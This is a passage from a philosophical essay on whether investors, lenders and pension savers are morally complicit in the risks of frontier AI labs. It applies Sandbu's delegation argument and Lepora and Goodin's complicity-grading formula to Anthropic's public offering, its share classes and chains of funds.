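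The first premise extends the familiar idea that if you get someone to commit a burglary for you, you are responsible for it too. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained how a crowd can also act through someone else. Each member authorises a common representative and owns whatever the representative does. But if the members limit his authority, none of them "owneth more than they gave him commission to act".

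The second premise is harder to defend, because shareholders rarely approve particular acts and often don't know about them. Sandbu draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that people are jointly ready to do something when each has expressed a willingness to do it if the others will, and all of them know this. They don't have to settle the details if they have agreed on how to decide them. In one of her examples, Peter asks his wife Rita, "Where are we going on holiday this year?" They have agreed that she may make the plans, so both are committed to going wherever she has chosen, although Peter doesn't yet know where that is.

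Sandbu thinks people who set up a company make the same sort of commitment. They put in capital and authorise a board to decide how to use it, within certain limits. When they sell their shares, the buyers take on that commitment. A bondholder has only a contract with the company, much as a supplier does.

The legal scholar Lynn Stout objects to treating shareholders as special because, in law, they don't own the company and have no automatic claim to its leftover profits. Sandbu accepts these legal points but says they don't determine what setting up a company means morally. The founders created an institution for acting together, while employees, suppliers and lenders only deal with it. The founders also gave up much of their legal control over the capital, presumably because they thought this would serve their shared goals. This suggests that they meant the managers to pursue those goals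 for them. Sandbu adds that managers who represent shareholders don't have to maximise profits, since people can't authorise a representative to do what they have no right to do themselves.

This theory treats the four buyers from the discussion of Kutz quite differently. The day trader and the illustrator who bought shares as a hedge are complicit for as long as they hold the shares, whatever they hoped would happen. That is a welcome result for the illustrator, since letting her off seemed too lenient. It is less plausible for a day trader who owns the shares for an afternoon and has agreed only to a price, whereas Peter agreed to let Rita choose. Sandbu could reply that anyone who knowingly buys a share accepts its terms, as a new member of a club accepts the authority of its committee. But he doesn't argue here for the claim that later shareholders inherit the founders' responsibility.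 He considers it relatively uncontroversial and refers readers to an unpublished manuscript.

Kutz himself objected at a conference in 2010 that Sandbu's arguments assume a strong notion of responsibility, one that involves blame or punishment. Harms such as climate change are usually unwanted side effects of legitimate business. For these, Kutz said, we should ask whether investors have a special role in paying for a change of course. Such a role is easier to establish than blame. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably be a side effect too. Sandbu replies that an investor still has to decide whether to hold the shares, and that she can't settle this by knowing what governments may fairly charge her.

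### Who enables a frontier lab

Sandbu's case against the enabling argument assumes that there are many investors and that each is insignificant, which is often untrue of frontier AI. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, at $124.6 million. A company that young has few backers and little income, so losing one backer can matter a great deal. These investors enabled what the company went on to do. Large companies can matter in later rounds too. Amazon promised about 41% of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Others might have filled the gap if Amazon had refused, but it is far from obvious that they would have.

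The BP example also works less well for AI labs. Someone who bought BP shares decades before 2010 was paying for an oil business in general, whereas only a few years ago an early backer of a lab paid to start the project that critics consider dangerous. It doesn't seem absurd to hold her more responsible than someone who bought the shares last week.

People who bought new shares in Anthropic's public offering also supplied capital, but it is harder to say what they made possible. According to SmartAsset, Anthropic already held about $131.85 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It could probably have trained its next models without selling the new shares. But he also puts its commitments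 to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The offering may therefore have enabled work some years away, and any one small buyer's part in that is tiny.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders sold all of the existing shares in the offering, 3,378,378 each. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million before fees. Since the new and old shares were identical, it may be impossible to say which buyers paid Anthropic and which paid a founder. The delegation argument doesn't need to answer this question, because all the buyers got the same relationship with the company.

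### Shareholders who can't win a vote

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
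| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the choice of the other three, according to NPR. Investors can't outvote the founders by buying more Class A shares, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share. Each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. That leaves about 39% for all the other Class A holders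 combined.

These shareholders may not have delegated anything. Sandbu says that shareholders delegate authority to managers partly by voting for them, but Class N holders ordinarily have no vote, and Class A holders can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together. People also can't delegate authority they don't have, and someone who bought Class A shares on the first day of trading never had any authority over Anthropic.

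On the other hand, Peter has let Rita decide for him even though he doesn't get a vote on the holiday. Sandbu's reply to Stout treats giving up control as evidence of delegation. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that they can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports. An investor who accepts those terms seems to trust the managers more than one who insists on a say.

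Whether a shareholder has delegated anything to the company seems to depend on whether she handed anything over to it. A buyer who paid for new shares in the offering had authority over her $83 and gave the money to Anthropic's managers to use as they saw fit. That looks like delegation, whether or not she can vote. A buyer on the secondary market paid another investor, so although she has accepted that other people will run the company, she hasn't authorised them to do anything with her money.

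If this is right, the secondary-market objection that Sandbu raised against the enabling argument also weakens his own delegation argument. He would answer that the secondary buyer inherits the founders' position, but at Anthropic the buyer gets a claim on the profits without the founders' authority, most of which they have kept through the Class F share. The delegation argument is therefore more convincing for investors who supply capital than for those who buy existing shares.

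Sandbu treats powerlessness as a factor that may reduce a shareholder's responsibility. Class A holders have a little power. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the votes that Class A holders cast. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an earlier design in which a large enough majority of stockholders acted as a check on the trustees. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. So the public's votes could help the founders remove a safeguard. But for a shareholder who objects to how the lab trains its models, selling is usually the only practical option.

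Votes are also a poor measure of influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A condition like that could put more pressure on the company than anything small shareholders do at its annual meeting.

### What a public-benefit charter authorises

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its S-1, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a purpose in its charter, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

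Hobbes said that people are responsible only for what they authorised. An investor might therefore argue in her defence that she authorised only responsible development, so if the lab is reckless, its managers have exceeded their authority.

The defence works for a clear breach, such as managers hiding a failed safety test from the board, but less well for the ordinary business of training and releasing models. The charter requires the company to develop advanced AI and leaves the board to judge what is responsible. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the law gives the board "legal latitude" in weighing its aims. Peter can't disown the holiday just because Rita chose badly, though he could if she had involved them both in a crime. Hardly any shareholder authorises wrongdoing as such, so if that were enough to clear them, the delegation argument would apply to almost no shareholder.

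The charter also raises the question of whether Anthropic acts for its investors at all. Anthropic's draft filing warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have studied companies with guardians who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have tried this, including Anthropic. One of the three failed spectacularly and another had a serious crisis.

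But acting on someone's behalf can mean acting for their benefit or on their authority. A guardian acts for a child's benefit without the child's authority. Sandbu's argument is about authority, and investors can authorise managers to put a mission ahead of profits, as the believer among the four buyers has done. The charter therefore doesn't excuse investors. Although the directors have to consider the general public's interests, the charter doesn't make the public complicit either, because the public authorised nothing.

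### Lenders to AI data centres

On Sandbu's view, people who lend money for AI data centres are much less to blame than shareholders. The bondholders who paid for SpaceX's Nvidia chips, for example, have not authorised anyone to act for them. But they know exactly what their money buys. Sandbu's point that a loan for a harmless purpose frees money for a harmful one does not excuse them, because if training powerful models is wrong, they have paid for the equipment used to do it.

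Broadcom is an even more awkward case for the delegation argument. Rijo reports that $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's rent for chips, with 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Broadcom therefore appears to be a large creditor as well as a shareholder. On the delegation argument, it is complicit mainly because of the $1 billion of shares it agreed to buy, although the $42 billion does far more to keep Anthropic supplied with chips.

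Some financing falls between debt and shares. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to notes that the company had to revalue as its stock rose. He regards these notes as effectively converted into shares already. Their holders were formally lenders but stood to gain as shareholders do. Sandbu acknowledges that real securities form a spectrum, which his two categories simplify.

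He also leaves bank loans out of his main argument and discusses them in a note. Banks often set conditions on what a borrower may do, usually for financial reasons. He thinks the presence of other lenders and the bank's ability to sell the loan normally weaken its responsibility, as they do for bondholders. But he concedes that the first bank to lend to a borrower with no other source of finance does enable what the borrower later does, and that his complicity argument may have to treat bank loans as more like shares than bonds.

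The first concession is clearly right. Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre for a lab, and only one bank will lend. The bank studies the plans and knows who the tenant will be, and if it refuses, the data centre won't be built. This is very close to the original case of the burglar who couldn't work until someone paid for his tools.

The second concession is harder to reconcile with Sandbu's theory. Setting conditions gives a bank some control over the borrower, but it doesn't mean the borrower acts for the bank. A landlord can forbid pets, but his tenants don't live in the flat on his behalf. If the bank shares responsibility for what happens in the data centre, the better reason is that it knowingly made the data centre possible. A small developer is more likely than OpenAI to depend on one bank. OpenAI's credit line comes from a group of banks, and the others could probably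 replace any one that withdrew.

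## Complicity by knowing contribution, and how to grade it

For Lepora and Goodin, a bank that pays for a lab's data centre might be complicit because it knew it was helping. This is a simpler explanation than Kutz or Sandbu can give. Lepora and Goodin also offer a formula for grading how much blame a helper deserves, which we can use to try to compare a fund that backed a lab in its first month with someone who puts fifty dollars a month into an index fund.

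### The knowledge threshold

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, a person is complicit in someone else's wrong if she meets three conditions:

1. She does something that contributes to the wrong, and does it neither by accident nor against her will.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or it is her own fault that she doesn't.
3. She knows that what the other person is doing is wrong, or it is her own fault that she doesn't.

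A knowing contributor need not want the wrong to happen or act together with the person who commits it. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz overlooks the difference between participating in a project, which people do from the inside, and contributing to it, which they can do from outside. If you give money to a Boy Scout collecting for his troop's project, you contribute to the project without joining the troop.

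The two accounts disagree about the illustrator who buys a lab's shares in case AI destroys her income. On Kutz's account she is not a participant, even if she bought new shares. On Lepora and Goodin's account, buying new shares makes her complicit if the lab is doing wrong and she knew or should have known it, because her money went to the lab. The day trader is less likely to be complicit. Her purchase pays another trader and probably changes nothing at the lab, and an act that could not affect the wrong is not a contribution.

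Lepora and Goodin argue that an investor can be complicit in harm she never intended. She must intend her own contribution, which is signing the cheque, but she need only foresee what the recipient does with the money, such as buying weapons and killing people.

Lepora and Goodin hold that a person "should have known" only what she could have found out, and only if it was worth her time and effort to do so. If a lab's managers secretly falsified a safety test, outside investors had no way of discovering it, so we can't say that they should have known. A buyer at Anthropic's listing could have read about catastrophic risk in the prospectus, and someone investing a large sum ought to have looked. A saver could find out in an afternoon which labs her index fund holds, though it is less clear that she ought to spend an afternoon on it. It is harder to say whether anyone can know that a lab is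 acting wrongly when informed people disagree about the danger.

Lepora and Goodin defend this low threshold by imagining that you give Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill someone. You meant only to hand over a match, but they argue that Sam's intention taints your act once you know about it. This is convincing when the helper knows what will happen next. But a great many people knowingly help a frontier lab, including its electricity supplier and its canteen caterers. If the lab is doing wrong and they know it, they all have a case to answer, although the caterers may have a good defence.

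### A doctor who treats a torture victim

Contributors to a symposium in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* tested this low threshold. In *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2017), Philippe Calain accepts that knowingly contributing is enough for complicity. He calls leaving shared purpose out of the definition "perhaps controversial" but finds it convincing.

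Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, also accepts the general thesis that it can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong whose purpose one doesn't share, if one can reasonably expect to reduce the victims' suffering. His doubts concern one of the book's main cases, in which a patient who is being tortured asks a doctor for treatment. Treating him may help the torturers to continue, but Lepora and Goodin think the doctor should respect his wishes. Shue replies that the psychological torture developed by the CIA is designed to make the victim regress to a compliant state, so the doctor can't tell whether the wishes are really his. The authorities would also stop her from getting to know him, and they control everything so tightly that she could do only what the torture requires.

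In their reply, Lepora and Goodin grant that such a victim might fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity, but they argue that refusing to treat him for that reason would abandon him. Refusal might also reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child, and if it furthered the torture in this way, it would itself be complicity. A third commentary, *The ethics of compromise* (Marks, 2017), discusses the book's treatment of compromise instead.

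The doctor's defence depends heavily on the victim's request. Financiers have no such request, because nobody has asked the people a lab may be endangering whether they want investors to help it. An investor who hopes to make the lab safer would need a different defence, and Shue's point about control would still apply to her if the lab left her no room to act independently.

### Conspiracy, collusion, connivance and condoning

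People use "complicity" for many kinds of involvement in wrongdoing, and Lepora and Goodin want to keep them apart. They made some of these distinctions in an earlier paper, *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011). Perpetrators of the 1994 genocide were allowed to run the camps and used refugees there as human shields, and Lepora and Goodin examine how far the aid organisations were complicit.

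Some of the terms describe co-principals. As Lawford-Smith explains, people conspire when they agree to do wrong together, and the agreement is itself a wrong. People cooperate when they share both the plan and the work of carrying it out, and they collude when they do this secretly. If a venture capitalist on a lab's board secretly arranged with the founders to release a model that had failed its safety tests, and helped them do it, she would be colluding, and "complicit" would be too mild a word for her role.

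Conniving is deliberately overlooking a wrong, as when a fund manager reads about a lab's misconduct and says nothing. Condoning is forgiving a wrong, as when shareholders vote to excuse the directors afterwards. Neither is complicity if it has no effect. But if the vote leads the directors to conclude that they can safely do the same again, it has contributed to the next wrong.

Most financiers, if they are involved at all, fall between these groups. They may simply contribute, or they may collaborate, which means accepting the principal's plan and acting on it without making it their own. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the theory, uses surveillance to illustrate the boundary. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses. Consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people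 are co-principals in the tracking.

Large investors may sometimes cross that boundary. Lawford-Smith thinks ordinary shoppers are too insignificant to conspire with clothing companies, but makes an exception for the few people who buy haute couture, because they can influence the designers. Several investors in frontier AI are in a similar position. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised about nine-tenths of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round. That gave them bargaining power, but bargaining power alone doesn't mean they agreed to anything wrong.

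### How much a financier contributes

Lepora and Goodin grade contributions along six dimensions. The most important for finance is centrality, which starts from the idea of an essential contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, a contribution is definitely essential if every way the wrong might happen requires it, and potentially essential if some of those ways do. A back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first assassin's gun might jam. She remains so even if his first shot is fatal, because Lepora and Goodin judge her by what anyone could have expected at the time.

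Centrality fills in the range between the extremes. We list the ways the wrong might happen and estimate how probable each one is. Then:

centrality = total probability of the ways that need this contribution ÷ total probability of all the ways

Suppose a fund is considering a new lab and thinks there is a 40% chance that the founders' dangerous model will be built, with or without the fund's money. That 40% is made up of a 20% chance that the model depends on this fund because nobody else would pay, a 15% chance that another fund would step in, and a 5% chance that a large technology company would hire the founders and build the model anyway. On these invented figures, the fund's money has a centrality of 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Lepora and Goodin also count the size of the contribution. An extra billion dollars may let a lab train a more dangerous model than the one it would have trained without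 the money.

Seed money therefore tends to be more central than late money. Each of Anthropic's few backers in 2021 may have been hard to replace, but someone who bought a hundred shares in its oversubscribed listing can hardly have been essential.

Seed investors are less complicit when judged by proximity, which depends on how many decisions and chance events still stand between the contribution and the wrong. After a seed round, the founders have to hire people, make discoveries and raise far more money before they can train a model that endangers anyone, and they might fail or change their minds at each stage. A lender who pays for the chips for a named training run is much closer, because the lab may only have to train the model and release it. Money for general purposes lies somewhere in between, since a lab might spend it on salaries, offices or safety research.

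Paying for a named training run also makes it hard to deny knowing what the money was for. It may not make the money more central, though, because the lab might otherwise have paid for the run itself.

Reversibility depends on whether the contribution locks in what follows. Seed money is usually spent within a couple of years, and the investor can't get it back by changing her mind. The banks behind OpenAI's credit line could still have withheld their money while the line remained undrawn, at least if their contract let them withdraw. Committed money can also bind the lab, because a lab that is sure of its funding can sign long contracts for chips and then has to earn enough to pay for them. Selling shares reverses very little. It ends the shareholder's exposure to the lab's fortunes, but the lab keeps whatever it received when it issued the shares.

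In their summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin describe temporality as how frequent a contribution is, and Lawford-Smith contrasts a one-off act with a repeated pattern. A fund that joins every round therefore scores higher than one that invests once. The previous dimensions already cover whether money arrives early or late. Acts that come after a wrong can also count if they help an ongoing practice continue. Refinancing a lab after a reckless release can't contribute to that release, but it may contribute to the next one.

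The remaining dimensions concern the contributor's relation to the principal's plan. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who make the plan from people who take it as given. They compare two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps plan it and one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but they play very different roles. An early investor who helps decide what the lab will build resembles the first scientist, while a bondholder resembles the second.

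Responsiveness is how closely the contributor and the principal adjust to each other. A chipmaker would score highly if it planned its production around a lab it had invested in and the lab planned its models around those chips. A day trader may react to the lab's news by the minute, but she would score low because the lab doesn't adjust to her.

### The formula

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, how much a complicit person is to blame depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing to it, how much she contributes and how far she shares the principal's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the arithmetic:

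blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor's responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing, and whether she knew or should have known that the principal was doing wrong. If any of these conditions is entirely unmet, she has no responsibility and therefore no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint helps the robbers, but the formula assigns him no blame because he did not act voluntarily.

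Badness describes the wrong rather than the person who commits it, so the person who does the worse thing may be less to blame. Lepora and Goodin describe a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing by shooting her, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, if a creditor threatened to bankrupt a lab unless it released a model before finishing the safety tests, the creditor might be more to blame than the managers who gave in. The threat of bankruptcy would excuse the managers much less than the threat to his wife excuses Jim.

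Contribution is a weighted average of the six dimensions. Shared purpose depends on how many of the principal's purposes the contributor shares, how strongly she holds them and how far they guide what she does. She can still be complicit if her shared purpose is zero, since the first half of the formula may still be positive. Disapproving of the wrong doesn't lower her score because, as Lawford-Smith reports, Lepora and Goodin think people ought to disapprove of wrongdoing anyway.

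The formula measures blame before any justification the investor may have.

### Three investors compared

Suppose a lab with three investors is wrongly exposing people to danger, and score the badness of that wrong at 1. The first investor put in seed money after studying the founders' plans and the warnings about them. She mainly wanted a return, but she also wanted the lab to succeed. The second read the prospectus and bought new shares when the lab went public, purely for profit. The third saves in an index fund that holds the lab among hundreds of other companies, and has never checked which companies those are. The scores below are invented.

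| Investor | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame for contributing | Blame for shared purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed seed investor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Informed buyer at the listing | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Index saver | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

The seed investor's total is 14 times the listing buyer's and 280 times the saver's. Contribution accounts for most of the difference. Even if we ignored shared purpose, the seed investor would still score ten times as high as the buyer, who knows just as much. The buyer scores twenty times as high as the saver because she has four times the responsibility and contributes five times as much. If the saver knew everything the buyer knows, her total would rise only to 0.008.

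But shared purpose can change the order. Another buyer at the listing might be just like the first except that she believes in the lab's mission, which gives her a shared purpose of 0.6. Her total is 0.04 + 0.48, or 0.52, almost as high as the seed investor's, although she contributed only a tenth as much.

In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blameworthiness (what she is to blame for) from its degree (how much she is to blame). Lepora and Goodin's number measures degree, so a score of 0.04 doesn't mean that the buyer is to blame for 4% of the danger. Kutz's principle is mainly about scope, because it makes each participant accountable for the whole of what the group does. The two theories can therefore both be right about a participant who did very little.

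### Problems with the arithmetic

The contribution scores in the example look reasonable, but the six dimensions don't automatically produce them. Here is one way to score the dimensions, again with invented figures. A higher irreversibility score means the contribution is harder to undo, and centrality rounds to zero for the last two investors.

| Investor | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Repetition | Planning role | Responsiveness | Plain average |
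|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed investor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Buyer at the listing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Index saver | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If all six dimensions count equally, the saver contributes as much as the buyer, because she saves every month. Her blame rises from 0.002 to 0.04 and the buyer's from 0.04 to 0.16, though nothing about their money has changed. Lawford-Smith gets a similar result for people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Their purchases are seldom central, but she expects them to score highly on contribution because they are usually irreversible and very often repeated. That seems wrong, because doing something a hundred times should matter only if it makes, or might make, some difference to the victims. Multiplying the other dimensions by centrality would be better than averaging them with it.

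Lepora and Goodin also need to justify multiplying the factors, and it isn't obvious that they do. Multiplying by responsibility ensures that someone who isn't responsible gets no blame, but so would many other formulas, such as taking the lowest of the three factors. The seed investor would then score 0.5 for contributing instead of 0.4, and no intuition about blame is precise enough to settle which is right.

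The choice matters more when we compare wrongs of very different sizes. Suppose the badness of a burglary is 1, and exposing the whole world to a risk of catastrophe is a million times worse. The index saver's blame is then 0.2 × 1,000,000 × 0.01, or 2,000. The woman who knowingly lends a burglar her ladder can't score more than 1 for contributing, so the saver seems at least two thousand times as blameworthy, which hardly anyone would believe. We could avoid this result by capping badness at 1, but then burglary would have to score almost nothing. A mere risk of catastrophe may be far less bad than a catastrophe, but a small chance of enormous harm could still outweigh a burglary many times over.

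The second half of the formula has the opposite fault, because it leaves out badness. A man who distracts a shop assistant while his friend steals a chocolate bar might have full responsibility, a contribution of 0.5 and a shared purpose of 0.5. If the badness of the theft is 0.01, he scores 0.005 for contributing and 0.5 for sharing his friend's purpose, a total of 0.505. A dealer who knowingly sells fuel to a death squad, but doesn't care what they do, might have full responsibility and a contribution of 0.1 to a wrong of badness 1. He scores 0.1, about a fifth as much as the shoplifter's friend.

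There is a good reason to count shared purpose in some way. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, argue that people who do wrong through a shared intention are normally more to blame than people who bring about the same wrong without one, because blame depends on a person's quality of will. Wanting a massacre shows a much worse will than wanting a stolen chocolate bar, which suggests multiplying shared purpose by badness as well. This wouldn't affect the three investors, whose example sets badness at 1, but it would put the fuel dealer well above the shoplifter's friend.

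Even with that repair, the believer is a problem. If she buys from another shareholder and her purchase has no effect on the lab, she isn't complicit at all, but if it has even the slightest effect, she crosses the threshold and her shared purpose adds 0.48. This large jump is hard to justify, and it would disappear if shared purpose only increased the blame for what a person contributed. Someone who contributed almost nothing would then bear almost no blame, however enthusiastic she was.

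We may also doubt that the believer shares a wrongful purpose. She and the lab both want to build powerful AI, but neither wants to endanger anyone. Lepora and Goodin reserve their harshest judgement for people who approve of the wrongdoing and share the wrongdoer's wrongful purposes. If the wrong is exposing people to danger, and the danger is an unwanted side effect, even the lab's most devoted backers might score zero on shared purpose. Otherwise an investor who hopes AI will cure diseases would deserve more blame than one who cares only about money.

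Despite these faults, the formula may be useful as a list of things to consider. The review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but likely to help people think through their predicaments. Lawford-Smith finds it hard to apply, and complains that Lepora and Goodin don't say what a complicit person must then do. The seed investor and the listing buyer still rank in the same order under most of the changes suggested above, but the exact ratio between their scores means nothing.

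### When other investors are waiting

Centrality depends on what would have happened if the financier had refused, which is often the hardest thing to find out. A review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* gives the example of a dealer who sells a rifle to an assassin. The dealer makes a difference in one sense, because the sale enables the assassination, but not in another, because other dealers would have sold the assassin a similar weapon.

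The formula for centrality has the same problem, because its result depends on how we count the ways a wrong might happen. We could count "the lab trains its model with Nvidia's money" and "the lab trains it with someone else's money" as two separate ways. Nvidia's money is then essential to the first, which may be by far the most probable. If we instead count "the lab raises the money it needs" as a single way, Nvidia is hardly essential. In their remarks about assassins, Lepora and Goodin ask whether the outcome would have been different had the person acted differently, which favours the second method.

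But the second method gives very low scores when everyone is replaceable. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets strike the victim's heart at the same moment. They say each shot was potentially essential, because the other three guns might have jammed. Suppose each gun jams once in a hundred shots. The chance that the other three all jam is one in a million, so the centrality of each shot is about 0.000001, although each marksman shot the victim through the heart. Lepora and Goodin could reply that the marksmen are co-principals, because their shots are part of the killing itself. But investors only pay for what the lab does, so that reply doesn't apply to them. If each of a lab's investors could easily be replaced, each would score close to zero for centrality, even though together they paid for everything.

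One answer to this is to look at thresholds. Lawford-Smith, drawing on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, imagines a shop that orders a hundred more T-shirts each time it sells a hundred. Only one purchase in a hundred triggers an order, and shoppers can't tell which. A share sale could work the same way if a lab's banks enlarged the offering by $100 million each time orders rose by that amount. A $10,000 order would then have a one in 10,000 chance of bringing the lab another $100 million, so on average it would bring in $10,000, the amount the buyer paid. She couldn't then say that her money made no difference.

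This answer fails if the offering has a fixed size and is already oversubscribed, because an extra order then raises no more money, except perhaps by pushing the price up slightly.

We also can't assume that another investor would always step in. OpenAI's lowered fundraising target in 2026 suggests that it couldn't count on replacing every investor who declined. Investors also watch each other. If a well-known fund studies a new lab closely and refuses to back it, others may refuse too, and the lab may lose far more than that fund's money. A prominent early investor who says that others would have invested anyway may well be wrong, because her refusal could have influenced their decisions.

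## Does distance through funds and managers dilute responsibility?

Many people with money in a frontier lab never decided to put it there. At least 18 US public pension funds hold stakes in Anthropic through private funds, according to a count by the Equable Institute, a non-profit, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). Their savers include teachers and police officers. Other Americans will gain a stake over time through index funds in their 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts offered by employers, according to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026). Several people stand between each of these savers and the lab, and most of those intermediaries could have acted differently. If the lab is doing wrong, are the savers less to blame because others made the decisions in between?

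### From a university endowment to a lab

A university endowment is a pool of donated money that the university invests to help pay its costs. Suppose an endowment puts $50 million into a venture capital fund, which then invests in a frontier lab.

The donors can't take their gifts back, and some may have died long ago. The university's governing board sets the general policy, and its investment staff choose the venture fund. The staff usually commit the money before the fund has picked its companies, so they are really choosing a few partners whose judgement they trust. They learn which companies they have paid for from the fund's later reports. By then it is hard to leave, because such commitments often last about ten years and an endowment that wants to get out early has to sell its stake to another investor, probably at a discount. It can more easily refuse to join the partners' next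 fund.

A venture fund's partners choose the lab, and they know far more about it than anyone else in the chain because they meet the founders and study the accounts. Spark Capital, for example, backed Anthropic in 2023, and its stake is now worth about $11 billion. Pension plans for public employees in Los Angeles and Orange County had committed money to Spark. An institution that joined a venture fund in 2020 could not have known it would be funding Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

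### From a worker's pension to listed shares

In the second chain, a worker's pension fund holds a company's shares because the company is in an index, a published list of companies that the fund copies.

| Link | What they choose | What they usually know | How they could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Nothing, or a fund from a short list | That the savings are partly in shares, but seldom which | Opt out or change jobs, often at a high cost |
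| Trustees | The manager and the index | Whatever the manager reports | Vote to replace either |
| Fund manager | How to track the index and often how to vote | Every company in the fund | Give up the contract |
| Index provider | The rules for entering the index | Which companies qualify | Holds no shares for the fund, but can change the rules |

New York City has five pension funds, each with a board of trustees that votes on investments. A board typically consists of the city comptroller (the city's elected chief financial officer), a mayoral appointee and several labour representatives, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Can Zohran Mamdani divest NYC from Israel?* (2025). The comptroller's staff recommend what to buy.

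The trustees can also replace a manager. In November 2025, Brad Lander, then the comptroller, urged them to seek new bids for $42.3 billion that BlackRock was managing. He wanted a manager that would press executives about climate change, and BlackRock had said it would not use its talks with executives to try to control companies, according to Newsmax's *NYC Comptroller's BlackRock Clash to Test Mamdani* (2025). A retired firefighter who agreed with Lander could not have moved any of that money herself.

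### Three views of dilution

On one view, the link between the saver and the lab weakens with every free choice that other people make along the way. The venture partners could have turned the lab down, and the endowment's staff could have picked other partners. Lepora and Goodin count choices like these when they measure proximity. Smith argues similarly that people have less control over an outcome when more events separate it from their decision.

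But the number of intermediaries alone can't determine how responsible an investor is. A woman who pays a go-between to find an arsonist is as guilty as one who finds the arsonist herself. The go-between also chose freely, but that doesn't reduce her guilt, because she knew what she was paying for and got it.

On another view, which Smith attributes to Kutz, people who invest through a fund must take responsibility for what its managers do on their behalf, because the managers are their chosen representatives. This extends to funds the idea of delegation that Sandbu applied only to direct investors. It has some force, since a saver who would be complicit if she bought a lab's shares herself shouldn't be able to escape complicity by having someone else buy them. But the manager is still responsible too, just as a lawyer who forges a document for a client is still guilty of forgery.

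A fund manager could say he only does what his clients pay him to do, while the clients say he made the decision. If both defences worked, a chain of people could willingly pay for something terrible without any of them being responsible.

As the third view explains, the manager and his clients are wrong to treat blame as a fixed total, so that the more one of them bears, the less is left for the others. If two people plan a murder and then recruit a third, the first two don't become any less guilty. Another hundred bombers over Dresden wouldn't have made each crew less accountable for the firestorm. Victims are owed a fixed amount of compensation, though, so if the lab or the manager pays it, the savers don't have to.

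A saver who hands her money to a manager doesn't seem any less to blame merely because the manager is also to blame. But she may know less about where the money goes, and have less control over it, than if she had invested it herself, and both of these can make her less blameworthy.

### Index funds and compulsory saving

Someone who buys an index fund can't leave out a company she objects to, so Smith asks whether she owns shares in that company voluntarily. On Aristotle's strict account, an act is involuntary only if it results from compulsion or ignorance. She could have chosen not to buy the fund, so she owns the shares voluntarily in this sense. Smith denies that voluntary ownership is enough to make her a participant in the company.

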